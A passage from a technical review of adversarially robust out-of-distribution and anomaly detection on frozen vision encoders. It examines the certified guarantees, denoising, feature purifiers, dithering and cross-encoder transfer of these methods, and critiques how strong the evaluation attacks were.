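| 2/255 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 0.0007% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 17 | effectively 0% |

At 8/255, the guarantee says only that the new median lies somewhere between the lowest and highest scores that noise could ever produce, which is no guarantee at all. At 2/255, the upper limit is a value that about seven noisy copies in a million exceed, and 25 copies can't reveal it. With 95% confidence, the highest of 25 scores is a valid upper limit only for budgets up to about 0.55/255. (These figures assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Stoica and colleagues do not state the scale of their noise, and if they added it to normalised images, the ratios would be several times larger.)

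Adding more noise can't save the guarantee at the usual budget of 8/255. Matching Chiang and colleagues' ratio of 1.44 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, which is more than the full range from black to white, and ROSS almost stops working at 0.25.

A detector may withstand an attack even when its guarantee is empty. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector within the guaranteed radius, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that the limits are probably loose. ROSS may be more robust than the theorem can show, but demonstrating that requires testing it with attacks.

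### Was the attack on ROSS strong enough?

The PGD attacks in the main test target the base score of a single image without added noise, not the ROSS score. Noise can disrupt a perturbation that was tuned without it, so the results may partly show that these perturbations are fragile. The number of noisy copies also hardly matters. When the attacker alters OOD images at 4/255, ROSS-GEN's AUROC is 72–73% with either 5 or 100 copies.

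An attacker who knows about the noise can look for a perturbation that works on most noisy copies. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used to attack randomised defences. For noise $\eta$, it uses the fact that

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g(x+\eta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\nabla_x\,g(x+\eta)\big]$$

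At each step, the attacker draws several noise patterns, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine recent defences relied on their gradients being hard to use, in some cases because of randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS using EOT with 5 samples on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They explain that EOT uses noisy gradient estimates, while gradients computed without noise are precise. They also cite *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that EOT has no advantage over PGD unless the noise is at least 0.5.

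*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) provides some independent support for this explanation, as it also found EOT no stronger than PGD against its own randomised defence. But Gao and colleagues' main finding is that most randomised defences have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD.

Five samples may also be too few. *DRIFT* (2025) tests a different randomised defence, a classifier, with 5, 10 and 20 samples per attack step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, more than 6 of those points came from going from 10 to 20, so even 20 samples may not have been enough.

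The median creates a further problem for an attacker who differentiates ROSS directly. A small change to the image moves the median only through the copy with the middle score, so the median's gradient ignores the other four copies. Stoica and colleagues do not say whether they differentiated ROSS directly. If they did, their attack followed a single noisy gradient at each step, plus whatever the median absolute deviation contributed, and its weakness would be little evidence that ROSS is robust.

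An attack aimed at the real target should not lose to one aimed at a substitute. When it does, the usual suspicion is that it got stuck or ran with poor settings. A stronger test of ROSS would include the following:

- Start from the perturbation that ordinary PGD finds, improve it against ROSS and keep the better of the two for each image. The result can't then be weaker than PGD.
- Average the gradient of the base score over at least 20 noise patterns, and increase the number until the results stop changing.
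- When raising the confidence of OOD images, also try to shrink $d$. With $t=0.6$ and $m=0.8$, reducing $d$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ROSS score from 1.8 to 10.8.
- Run the attack at 8/255, on CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10, and alter both kinds of image.

Fixing the noise would be a useful check on the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends using one random choice throughout, and treats an attack that still fails as probably broken. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) converts randomised defences into deterministic ones. The conversion did not reduce their robustness, so their robustness did not come from randomness. ROSS would be easy to make deterministic by using the same 25 noise patterns for every image.

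Averaging gradients works less well against defences that use a lot of randomness. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the averaged gradient had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the random choices the defence actually made. This should matter less for ROSS, because a median over 25 copies depends less on any single draw.

Stoica and colleagues also report that black-box attacks did not reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255, but they give no details. The 59% on CIFAR-10 is best read as an upper limit until someone runs a stronger adaptive attack.

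### Removing the noise before scoring

Noise lowers a frozen network's accuracy because the network was not trained to handle it. Chiang and colleagues reduced this loss by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an object detector. The detector's average precision was 48.7% without smoothing, 9.5% with smoothing alone, and 32.0% with smoothing and the denoiser.

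*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents DISTRO, an OOD detection method that adds noise to the image, removes it with a single step of a pretrained diffusion model, and then classifies the result. More steps could lead the diffusion model to add details that weren't in the original, which might make an OOD image look like an ID one.

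DISTRO also includes the separate detection network of ProoD, which estimates the probability $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$ that the image is ID. It combines this with the classifier's probability for class $y$ on the denoised image $\tilde x$:

$$P(y\mid x)=P(\text{ID}\mid x)\,p_y(\tilde x)+\frac{1-P(\text{ID}\mid x)}{K}$$

With ten classes, if the classifier is 99% confident but the detection network gives the image a 10% chance of being ID, the combined confidence is only about 19%.

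The table shows results for CIFAR-10, averaged over the OOD datasets. The attack changes only OOD images, by at most 0.01 per pixel (about 2.6/255).

| Method | Classification accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
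| ACET | 91.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0.0% |

The denoiser barely lowers performance on clean images and adds 19 points under attack. It does not improve the per-pixel guarantee, which comes entirely from ProoD's detection network. The gain under attack also depends on the trained models. When Franco and colleagues retrained every method on the same ResNet-18 architecture, DISTRO reached 71.7% and ProoD 64.6%, a gap of 7.1 points.

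DISTRO raises the same doubt as ROSS about whether the attack was strong enough. Franco and colleagues note that the diffusion step adds variance to the gradients and makes standard attacks much less effective, so they also measured classification accuracy with a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. But for the attacks on OOD images, they used the settings from ProoD, which has no randomness to average over.

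They also derive a Euclidean guarantee that applies to any classifier. Let $p$ be the highest class probability after averaging over noisy copies. If $p$ is above 1/2, then for any change shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the highest averaged probability is at most

$$p+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $p=0.6$ and $\sigma=0.12$, no change shorter than 0.03 can raise the confidence above 0.80. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows much longer changes, up to 1.74. For $p$ above about 0.66, the limit exceeds 1, so it excludes no confidence value.

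Franco and colleagues report a "guaranteed" AUROC of 89.0% for this Euclidean case, but this is really a clean AUROC for the smoothed classifier, with all the low scores tied. They compute the limit for both ID and OOD images and compare the results. Since the limit rises with $p$, this gives the same ranking as comparing the values of $p$ without any attack. They also assign a score of zero to every image with $p$ of 1/2 or less, so OOD images for which the theorem guarantees nothing count as correctly detected.

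Computing the Euclidean limit takes 10,000 noisy copies per image, compared with 25 for ROSS. DISTRO also needs ProoD's detection network and a diffusion denoiser suited to the kind of image, neither of which depends on the encoder's features. *Beyond Classification* (2025) puts the same kind of denoiser in front of off-the-shelf vision encoders and studies tasks other than classification. A defender could keep the denoiser when changing encoders but would need to refit any head that uses the features.

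## Can a small trained module protect a detector on a frozen encoder?

ROSS and DISTRO leave the encoder's weights unchanged and alter the image before it reaches the encoder. A defender can also train a small network to repair the features the encoder produces. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) does both in a factory-inspection detector that uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder and needs only a few pictures of flawless products.

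### A memory of image patches

DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and returns a feature vector for each. Khan and Krawczyk use its smallest version on images of 448 × 448 pixels, which gives 1,024 patches with 384 features each. They pass the reference images through the encoder and store the patch vectors in a memory $\mathcal M$. Four reference images give 4,096 vectors before any background filtering or rotated copies.

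A patch with features $p$ gets the score

$$a(p)=\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\tfrac12\lVert\bar p-\bar m\rVert_2^2$$

where the bars mean that both vectors are scaled to length 1. This is a k-NN score with $k=1$, computed patch by patch. Together, the patch scores form a map of where the defect is. The OOD score of the whole image is the mean of the highest 1% of patch scores, or about ten patches, because a scratch may affect only a few of them.

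### Attacking through an imitation

Khan and Krawczyk argue that the k-NN distance gives PGD a poor gradient, because the nearest stored vector can change from one step to the next and make the gradient jump. They instead attack the DistanceProbe, a three-layer network that predicts a patch's distance to the memory from its features. They train it on patches from 50 other normal images, with $\log(1+a)$ as the target. In every product category, its predictions have a rank correlation above 0.85 with the true distances.

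The attack takes 20 PGD steps through the encoder and the probe. If $\hat a_j$ is the predicted score of patch $j$, $I_0$ the set of normal patches and $I_1$ the set of defective ones, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{|I_0|}\sum_{j\in I_0}\hat a_j-\frac{1}{|I_1|}\sum_{j\in I_1}\hat a_j$$

This makes normal patches look defective and defective patches look normal.

### Shifting the image and repairing its features

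The first part of the defence, PatchShift, relies on the encoder's fixed grid of patches. An attacker tunes the perturbation to that grid, so moving the image by a few pixels misaligns the two. PatchShift scores the original image and seven copies, each with up to 7 rows of pixels removed from the top and up to 7 columns from the left. It crops each copy to whole patches. For example, removing 5 rows leaves 443, enough for 31 patches instead of 32. It then stretches the eight score maps to the same size, takes the median at each position and smooths the result with a small median filter. Each image needs eight passes through the encoder.

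The second part, the FeaturePurifier, is a network with two layers that adds a correction to each patch vector before the search for its nearest neighbour:

$$h(p)=p+V_2\,\max(0,\,V_1p+c_1)+c_2$$

$V_2$ and $c_2$ start at zero, so the purifier initially changes nothing. It has about 296,000 parameters, compared with 22 million in the encoder. For each reference image, Khan and Krawczyk make four copies with Gaussian noise and one copy attacked through the DistanceProbe. These give $M$ pairs of a clean patch vector $p_n$ and its perturbed version $\tilde p_n$, and training minimises

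$$\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert h(\tilde p_n)-p_n\rVert_2^2+\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert h(p_n)-p_n\rVert_2^2$$

The first term trains the purifier to move perturbed features back to their clean values, and the second trains it to leave clean features unchanged. Suppose features are one-dimensional, and a clean patch at 2 has an attacked copy at 5. A purifier that subtracted 3 from everything would make the first term zero, but it would also move the clean patch to −1, making the second term 3² = 9. To keep both terms small, the purifier has to learn which features need correcting.

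The attacked copies used in the defence come from the DistanceProbe, which needs 50 normal images in addition to the reference images, although Khan and Krawczyk say the defence uses only the reference images. A defender with only four images would have to train the probe on those or rely on the noisy copies.

### Results with four reference images

The main test uses the datasets MVTec-AD, VisA (which includes circuit boards, capsules and snacks) and MPDD (metal parts). The table gives AUROC for whole images at 8/255.

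| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 97.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 89.5% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 76.3% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The defence lowers performance on clean images only slightly and raises attacked AUROC by 27 to 50 points. On VisA and MPDD, though, attacked AUROC remains closer to guessing than to reliable detection. More reference images help, and on MVTec-AD attacked AUROC rises from 65.1% with one image to 82.6% with eight. Results also vary widely by product. With one reference image, attacked AUROC is 99.7% on leather and 27.0% on screws.

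The two parts of the defence do different things. The next table adds per-region overlap (PRO), which measures how well the score map covers each defective region.

| Defence | MVTec-AD, AUROC | MVTec-AD, PRO | VisA, AUROC | VisA, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 20.7% |
| PatchShift only | 53.7% | 40.1% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| FeaturePurifier only | 78.4% | 52.8% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
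| Both | 76.2% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 72.1% |

The purifier alone is slightly better than the purifier combined with PatchShift at deciding whether an image contains a defect, and it needs one pass through the encoder instead of eight. PatchShift is worth the extra passes only if the inspector also wants to know where the defect is. Its median filters may be removing some of the isolated high scores that reveal a small defect.

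Khan and Krawczyk also compare their defence with *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025), a detector that trains its own encoder on attacked images and uses the full set of normal images. They reran PatchGuard with 20 PGD steps at 8/255.

| Dataset | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, attacked | Frozen DINOv2 with both defences, clean | Frozen DINOv2 with both defences, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
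| MVTec-AD | 92.7% | 68.3% | 97.7% | 76.2% |
| VisA | 90.8% | 75.8% | 89.5% | 61.8% |
| MPDD | 85.8% | 70.6% | 76.3% | 59.4% |

Under attack, PatchGuard beats the frozen detector at image-level detection by 14 points on VisA and 11 on MPDD. Whether it loses on MVTec-AD depends on which attack one counts. The adaptive attack lowers the frozen detector to 67.1%, while the strongest attack that Nafez and colleagues tried on PatchGuard lowered it to 69.2%. The frozen detector locates defects better on MVTec-AD and VisA, where its pixel-level AUROC under attack is about 6 points higher. COBRA, another adversarially trained detector, reached 75.1% on MVTec-AD, but at an attack budget of only 2/255.

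### Was the imitation good enough?

All the frozen detector's results under attack depend on how well the DistanceProbe approximates the real score. Attacks on similar undefended detectors did much more damage on MVTec-AD.

| Undefended detector | Attack | Budget | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN on whole-image features, ResNet-18 | 100 steps on the k-NN score | 2/255 | 0.0% |
| PatchCore, tested by Mirzaei and colleagues | 100 steps | 2/255 | 7.2% |
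| PatchCore, tested by Nafez and colleagues | 1,000 steps | 8/255 | 3.9% |
| k-NN on patch features, DINOv2 | 20 steps on the DistanceProbe | 8/255 | 25.8% |

The first row, the ordinary-encoder version of ZARND from Mirzaei and colleagues, shows that an attacker can successfully follow the gradient of a k-NN score despite the jumps. PatchCore is the closer comparison because it also stores patch features and looks up the nearest one. Nafez and colleagues lowered it to 1.7% on VisA and 6.8% on MPDD, compared with 24.9% and 32.1% for the DistanceProbe attack on DINOv2.

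The encoders differ, so these comparisons don't prove that the probe is weak. DINOv2 could be harder to attack, as it was in the fake-image experiments of Musso and colleagues. But in *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the same small version of DINOv2 on image retrieval, which also relies on finding similar features. With 50 PGD steps at 3/255, they lowered its mean average precision from 84.5% to 0.5%. The attack pushed each image's features away from their original values, which is roughly what it takes to raise a false alarm on a normal image.

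A more specific problem is that the attack's objective doesn't match the image-level score. Suppose a defective image has 50 defective patches that score 0.6, and its normal patches score 0.1. The attack lowers the defective patches' scores to 0.2 and raises the normal ones to 0.5. This reverses the map, but the ten highest scores are still about 0.5, so the detector may still flag the image. To make the detector miss the defect, an attacker should lower every patch's score. This mismatch may be why the attack damages localisation more than detection.

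The purifier also has an advantage in the main test because it was trained on the same kind of attack. Khan and Krawczyk address this with an adaptive attack that passes gradients through the purifier and averages them over ten random shifts. The attack uses a smooth approximation of the gradient for the shifting step, and it appears to still use the DistanceProbe instead of the true distance.

They conclude that the results rule out misleading gradients, but the adaptive attack is weaker than ordinary PGD in three of six comparisons (AUROC on VisA, and PRO on both VisA and MVTec-AD). As with ROSS, this suggests that the attack was poorly tuned. They also point out that AUROC declines gradually as the budget grows and is still 67.0% on MVTec-AD at 16/255. The gradual decline could reflect real robustness or an attack that uses the extra budget poorly.

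In a further test with a Euclidean attack budget of 64/255, the AUROC on MVTec-AD was 93.6%. This test adds little evidence, because a per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change up to 97 times larger at this image size.

Khan and Krawczyk left out AutoAttack because it assumes a classifier with logits. Mirzaei and colleagues had already adapted it to k-NN scores, however, and one of its components, Square, needs only scores and no gradients. An attacker could also avoid the jumping gradient by replacing the minimum with a smooth version,

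$$-T\log\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}e^{-\lVert\bar p-\bar m\rVert_2^2/(2T)}$$

which draws on several nearby vectors at once and approaches the true distance as $T$ shrinks. For defective patches, it would be simpler still to choose a normal vector from the memory and pull the patch's purified features towards it. Until someone runs such attacks, 67.1%, 61.8% and 55.4% are the best available upper limits for the three datasets.

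### Calibration heads for many kinds of input

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, apply a similar idea to classification. They study encoders such as UniBind, which places images, video, audio, thermal images and other inputs in one feature space. The classifier picks the class whose fixed central vector is closest in direction to the input's features. Liao and colleagues freeze the encoder and these class vectors, and add a small "calibration head" for each kind of input.

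Training has two stages. The head $h$ first learns to reproduce the encoder's clean features. A frozen copy $h_{\text{ref}}$ then serves as a reference while $h$ trains on attacked inputs. The simplest of three losses is

$$\lVert h(\phi(x+\delta))-h_{\text{ref}}(\phi(x))\rVert_2^2$$

which resembles the first term of the purifier's loss. The second loss uses labels and trains the head to classify attacked inputs correctly. The third is contrastive, so it pulls together the features of inputs from the same class, clean or attacked, and pushes other classes away. Most heads took less than three hours to train on one graphics card.

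Liao and colleagues trained with one component of AutoAttack, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, at 8/255. They tested with all four components, except on thermal images, where they used two. The table gives UniBind's accuracy with the label-based loss.

| Input | No head, clean | No head, 8/255 | With head, clean | With head, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 82.9% | 0.3% | 63.8% | 4.7% |
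| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7% | 13.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% |
| 3D point clouds | 71.8% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 61.5% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% | 0.2% | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Audio | 70.6% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 48.3% |

Some of these gains can't be real robustness. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can't exceed clean accuracy. Yet on thermal images, the reported accuracy under attack is 24 points higher than clean accuracy, and it rises with the attack budget, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255. The test inputs were probably generated by attacking the original encoder without the head.

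The thermal dataset has only two classes, person and background. The attack makes the original classifier wrong 99.8% of the time, so a head could reach 99.8% accuracy by recognising attacked images and reversing the answer. An attacker who included the head in the gradient would remove that clue. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so ruling out one answer barely narrows the choice, and the head recovers almost no accuracy. Training with the contrastive loss keeps clean accuracy on ImageNet at 82.8%, but accuracy under attack at 8/255 is still only 5.3%.

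The head's robustness depends heavily on its design. On audio, a version with fewer trainable parameters keeps clean accuracy at 70.5%, but its accuracy under attack is 2.3% instead of 48.3%. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen encoder may not be enough if an attack corrupts its features badly. They also don't test OOD detection, so their results mainly show that a small head can learn to undo a known attack.

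### What can a module repair after the encoder?

A purifier or calibration head computes its output from the encoder's features, so it can't separate two images whose features an attacker has made identical. If the purifier's 78.4% on MVTec-AD held against every attack, then by the overlap argument, an attacker could match the features of at most 43% of normal–defective pairs.

That isn't impossible for a detector that uses patches. The purifier receives 1,024 vectors of 384 numbers, or 393,216 numbers, and the image has 602,112 colour values. Matching all those features exactly should be much harder than matching one vector for the whole image, but an attacker can succeed by bringing each defective patch close to any normal vector in the memory.

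Where features do overlap, the purifier $h$ is trained towards an output between the correct values. Suppose one clean normal patch has the feature 2 and another has the feature 6, and an attack moves the first to 6. The first term of the loss is then smallest at $h(6)=2$ and the second at $h(6)=6$. Their sum, $(h(6)-2)^2+(h(6)-6)^2$, is smallest at $h(6)=4$, which is wrong for both patches.

Without overlaps, a purifier can still help by reducing how far an attack moves the features, while preserving the gaps between clean scores. Its training encourages this only for normal patches. It never sees a defective patch that an attack has disguised as normal, so it isn't trained to make such a patch look defective again, and it may even pull defects closer to the memory. It should therefore prevent false alarms better than missed defects, but Khan and Krawczyk don't report separate results for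 the two.

Other attempts to add a better head have done much worse under direct attack. Nafez and colleagues gave several detectors adversarially trained encoders, which should make the head's task easier. On MVTec-AD, under 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255, PatchCore reached 14.3%. SimpleNet and GeneralAD, whose heads were also trained on perturbed features, reached 18.1% and 24.7%. These detectors were baselines for PatchGuard, so they may not have been tuned ideally. Even so, it would be surprising if a small purifier on an ordinary encoder really kept 67%. A weak attack seems a more likely explanation for much of the gap.

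### Reducing the colours before encoding

A module in front of the encoder can change the overlaps themselves. Dithering, for example, takes little compute and needs no training. Belousov and colleagues use the Floyd–Steinberg method, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels.

With three levels, the allowed values are 0, 0.5 and 1. A pixel at 0.3 rounds to 0.5, which is 0.2 too bright. The method subtracts 7/16 of that error from the pixel to its right and the rest from three pixels in the row below. If the pixel to the right was also 0.3, it falls to about 0.21 and rounds to 0. The region keeps roughly the same average colour but loses the attacker's pattern of tiny changes. A Gaussian blur can then smooth out the dots.

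Belousov and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval, and on a vision-language model for captioning images and answering questions about them. None of these tasks is OOD detection. The table gives classification accuracy at 3/255. The structure invariant attack (SIA) averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of an image, so its perturbations tend to survive preprocessing.

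| Preprocessing | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA that imitates colour rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | not reported |
| Blur only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Three-level dithering | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Three-level dithering, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Diffusion denoiser, high noise | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 78.0% |

Dithering with blur nearly matches the diffusion denoiser under the last attack and is 10 points more accurate on clean images. But blur alone does almost as well against PGD, so dithering helps much only against SIA. Without blur, accuracy under SIA falls from 75.2% with three rounding levels to 6.4% with eight, because finer rounding lets more of the perturbation through.

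The last column probably doesn't show the worst case. The attacker imitates the rounding during some or all steps, but Belousov and colleagues don't describe including the blur. Blur is easy to differentiate and barely weakens perturbations that vary slowly across the image, so an attacker who accounted for it could search for those. Imitating the rounding can also severely weaken the attack. When the attacker rounds at every step, accuracy on the undefended model rises from 0.4% to 91.6%.

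Dithering would be easy to add to a k-NN detector. The developer would dither both the reference images and the test images so that they match, then refit the detector once. The main risk is that the detector would miss fine details. Three-level dithering with blur lowers DINOv2's segmentation score on clean images from 79.3% to 72.1%, and a blur several pixels wide could erase a hairline scratch. Dithering with blur might do less harm when whole objects distinguish OOD images from ID ones, but that needs testing with an attack that passes through the dithering, the blur and the OOD score together.

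## Does a detector that works on one encoder work on another?

Most developers of defended detectors report their main results on a single kind of encoder. There is plenty of evidence on how far such results carry over to other encoders when the inputs are not attacked.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

A detector that works well on one network can fail on another that differs only in how it was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates this effect by testing 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. Their training methods include adversarial training, various ways of altering the training images, pretraining without labels, and long modern schedules. The eight OOD datasets range from objects that resemble ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and artificial test images.

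The table shows results for two of the detectors under four training recipes, with iNaturalist nature photographs as OOD data. One detector uses the largest raw logit as its score. The other, ReAct, caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. MixUp and CutMix train the network on blends of two images, and TorchVision 2 combines both with further regularisation.

| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
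|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct is clearly the better detector on the original network but the worse one on the most accurate network. It relies on the original training recipe giving ID images a nearly constant average activation and OOD images lower, more variable ones. The newer recipes compress the features, and TorchVision 2 makes near-zero activations more than a hundred times as common. With these recipes, ReAct's capping of large activations does little to separate ID from OOD images.

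ReAct failed even though the study retuned each detector's settings on validation data that included OOD images. ReAct's cap, for example, could be set anywhere from the 70th to the 99th percentile of the activations. A developer without OOD examples can't tune this way, and one who keeps the old settings should expect no better results.

In an analysis of variance, the kind of OOD data accounts for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of network alone for 10% and the choice of detector alone for 7%. The pairing of detector and network accounts for another 21%, or about a third when the analysis leaves out the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors struggle. So it makes more sense to look for a detector that suits a given network than for one that is best overall.

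SCALE, which rescales activations, has the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but that rank is only 5.15, so about four others beat it on a typical network. GRAM is steadier, losing an average of 1.7 points of AUROC when the recipe changes from the original, compared with 2.2 for the distance-based fDBD. However, GRAM compares correlations among features at many layers with those of ID images, so it needs access to the network's intermediate layers.

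A network's classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well detectors will work on it. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image, has 77.6% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 89.7% across all detectors and datasets. A ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss has nearly the same accuracy, 77.4%, but a mean AUROC of only 79.0%.

The choice of network often matters most for OOD images that should be easy to detect, such as handwritten digits. This may be because the final layer discards the simple visual cues that distinguish these images. GRAM also uses earlier layers and detects these images well, which fits this explanation.

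### The clean cost of a robust encoder

Standard detector heads collapsed under attack on ordinary encoders, so the study's adversarially trained networks are of particular interest. The table shows ResNet-50s trained with PGD at increasing per-pixel budgets. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets, with no attack on the test images.

| Budget in training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
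|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 76% | 89% | 42% |
| 0.5/255 | 74% | 87% | 48% |
| 1/255 | 72% | 86% | 53% |
| 2/255 | 69% | 83% | 59% |
| 4/255 | 64% | 80% | 65% |
| 8/255 | 55% | 71% | 73% |

Training at the usual budget of 8/255 costs the average detector 18 points of AUROC before anyone attacks it.

Some of this loss comes from lower classification accuracy. Softmax confidence tends to be low on images that the network misclassifies, so a detector based on it confuses them with OOD images. Across the 56 networks, its typical AUROC is 90.7% for ID images that the network classifies correctly and 67.7% for those it misclassifies. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. That gives 85.2% for a network with 76% accuracy and 80.4% for one with 55%, so the extra mistakes alone would lower the AUROC by nearly 5 points. GRAM avoids this drop because its AUROC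 is 89.7% on both groups.

Distance-based detectors also lose less performance on robust encoders. Across the adversarially trained networks, AUROC changes steeply with accuracy for softmax confidence and GEN but only modestly for k-NN and fDBD. This agrees with the ZARND experiments of Mirzaei and colleagues, where replacing an ordinary ResNet-18 with a robust one lowered the clean AUROC of a k-NN detector on CIFAR-10 by only 4 points. A developer who switches to a robust encoder may therefore need to switch detectors too, even if the old detector worked very well on the old encoder. *One Model, Many Behaviors* includes no attacks on the OOD score, so it measures how much robust encoders reduce detection performance on clean inputs but not how much they improve it under attack.

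### Do stronger encoders make the choice easier?

Barkley and colleagues compare two label-free detectors on 59 combinations of frozen encoder and task. One is the Mahalanobis score. The other, ReSCOPED, uses a small diffusion model to estimate $s(z)$, the gradient of the log-density of ID features, and then computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla_z s(z)}$$

ReSCOPED flags an input if its value of $T$ is unusual among ID inputs. Suppose the ID features follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Then $s(z)=-z$ and $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. When $d$ is large, nearly all ID features lie in a thin shell around the mean, where $T$ is close to 1. An input whose features equal the mean has $T=0$, so ReSCOPED flags it, while the Mahalanobis detector rates it as the most normal input possible.

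With features from BERT, an older language model, ReSCOPED does better on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, while Mahalanobis does better on SST, a set of film reviews. Barkley and colleagues find that both detectors improve with stronger encoders and the gap between them becomes negligible. This happens with the image encoder DINOv3 and with the Qwen3 language models as they grow from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

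This is encouraging for plug-and-play use, but both detectors measure where an input's features lie relative to ID features, and such detectors already transfer fairly well between encoders. *One Model, Many Behaviors* includes a smaller test on four ViT-B/16 transformers, in which detectors based on distances or feature statistics still worked well, while those that reshape activations got much worse. With a strong encoder, the choice among distance-based detectors may not matter, but ReAct, which reshapes activations, may still perform poorly.

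PRO, which searches for lower confidence near an image, also gives inconsistent gains across models. This is expected, because the drop in confidence within a small search depends on how steeply the network's outputs change around the image, which training affects.

A high AUROC on clean inputs with a large encoder doesn't imply robustness either. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, ReSCOPED reaches an AUROC of 94.3% on a frozen DINOv3-L. Fort's fine-tuned transformer scored higher on the same pair of datasets, but its AUROC fell below 50% under attack.

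### Attacked detectors on more than one encoder

Khan and Krawczyk describe their defence, which shifts the image and repairs its features, as "backbone-agnostic". They tested it on three sizes of one encoder, DINOv2. Under attack on MVTec-AD, AUROC was 76.2% with the small version, 68.0% with the base version and 69.8% with the large one. They resized and retrained the modules for each version because the patch vectors have 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers respectively. Using the defence with another encoder therefore means training a new feature purifier.

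The drop of 6 to 8 points could have several causes. A purifier for a larger encoder has to correct more numbers per patch, with no more reference images to learn from. The larger encoders may also be easier to attack. All three figures come from the ordinary attack. If the adaptive attack lowered the larger versions by as much as it lowered the small one, they would fall to about 59% and 61%.

Three sizes of DINOv2 provide only a mild test of portability, because the models share a patch size and a training method, and all three were trained to imitate the same larger network. DINOv2 was also the hardest encoder to attack in the fake-image experiments of Musso and colleagues, so some of the defence's robustness may come from the encoder. The design can reasonably be called "backbone-agnostic" for vision transformers that give access to their patch features, but the results under attack cover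 only the DINOv2 family.

Stoica and colleagues call ROSS "model-agnostic", but they attacked it only on ResNet-18 networks with CIFAR images. ROSS takes the median score over noisy copies of an image and includes a stability bonus. The best weight for that bonus varies by dataset, and finding it normally takes OOD examples. A developer could instead use one weight everywhere and accept somewhat worse detection.

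The CIFAR results may not carry over to encoders that take larger images. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so a per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to about 12.2, compared with 1.74 for a CIFAR image. At the same noise level of 0.1, the attack can be 122 times the noise's standard deviation, compared with 17 times on CIFAR. But a network can average random noise over more pixels in a larger image, so it may tolerate a higher noise level. Finding out which effect matters more requires attacking the larger encoder.

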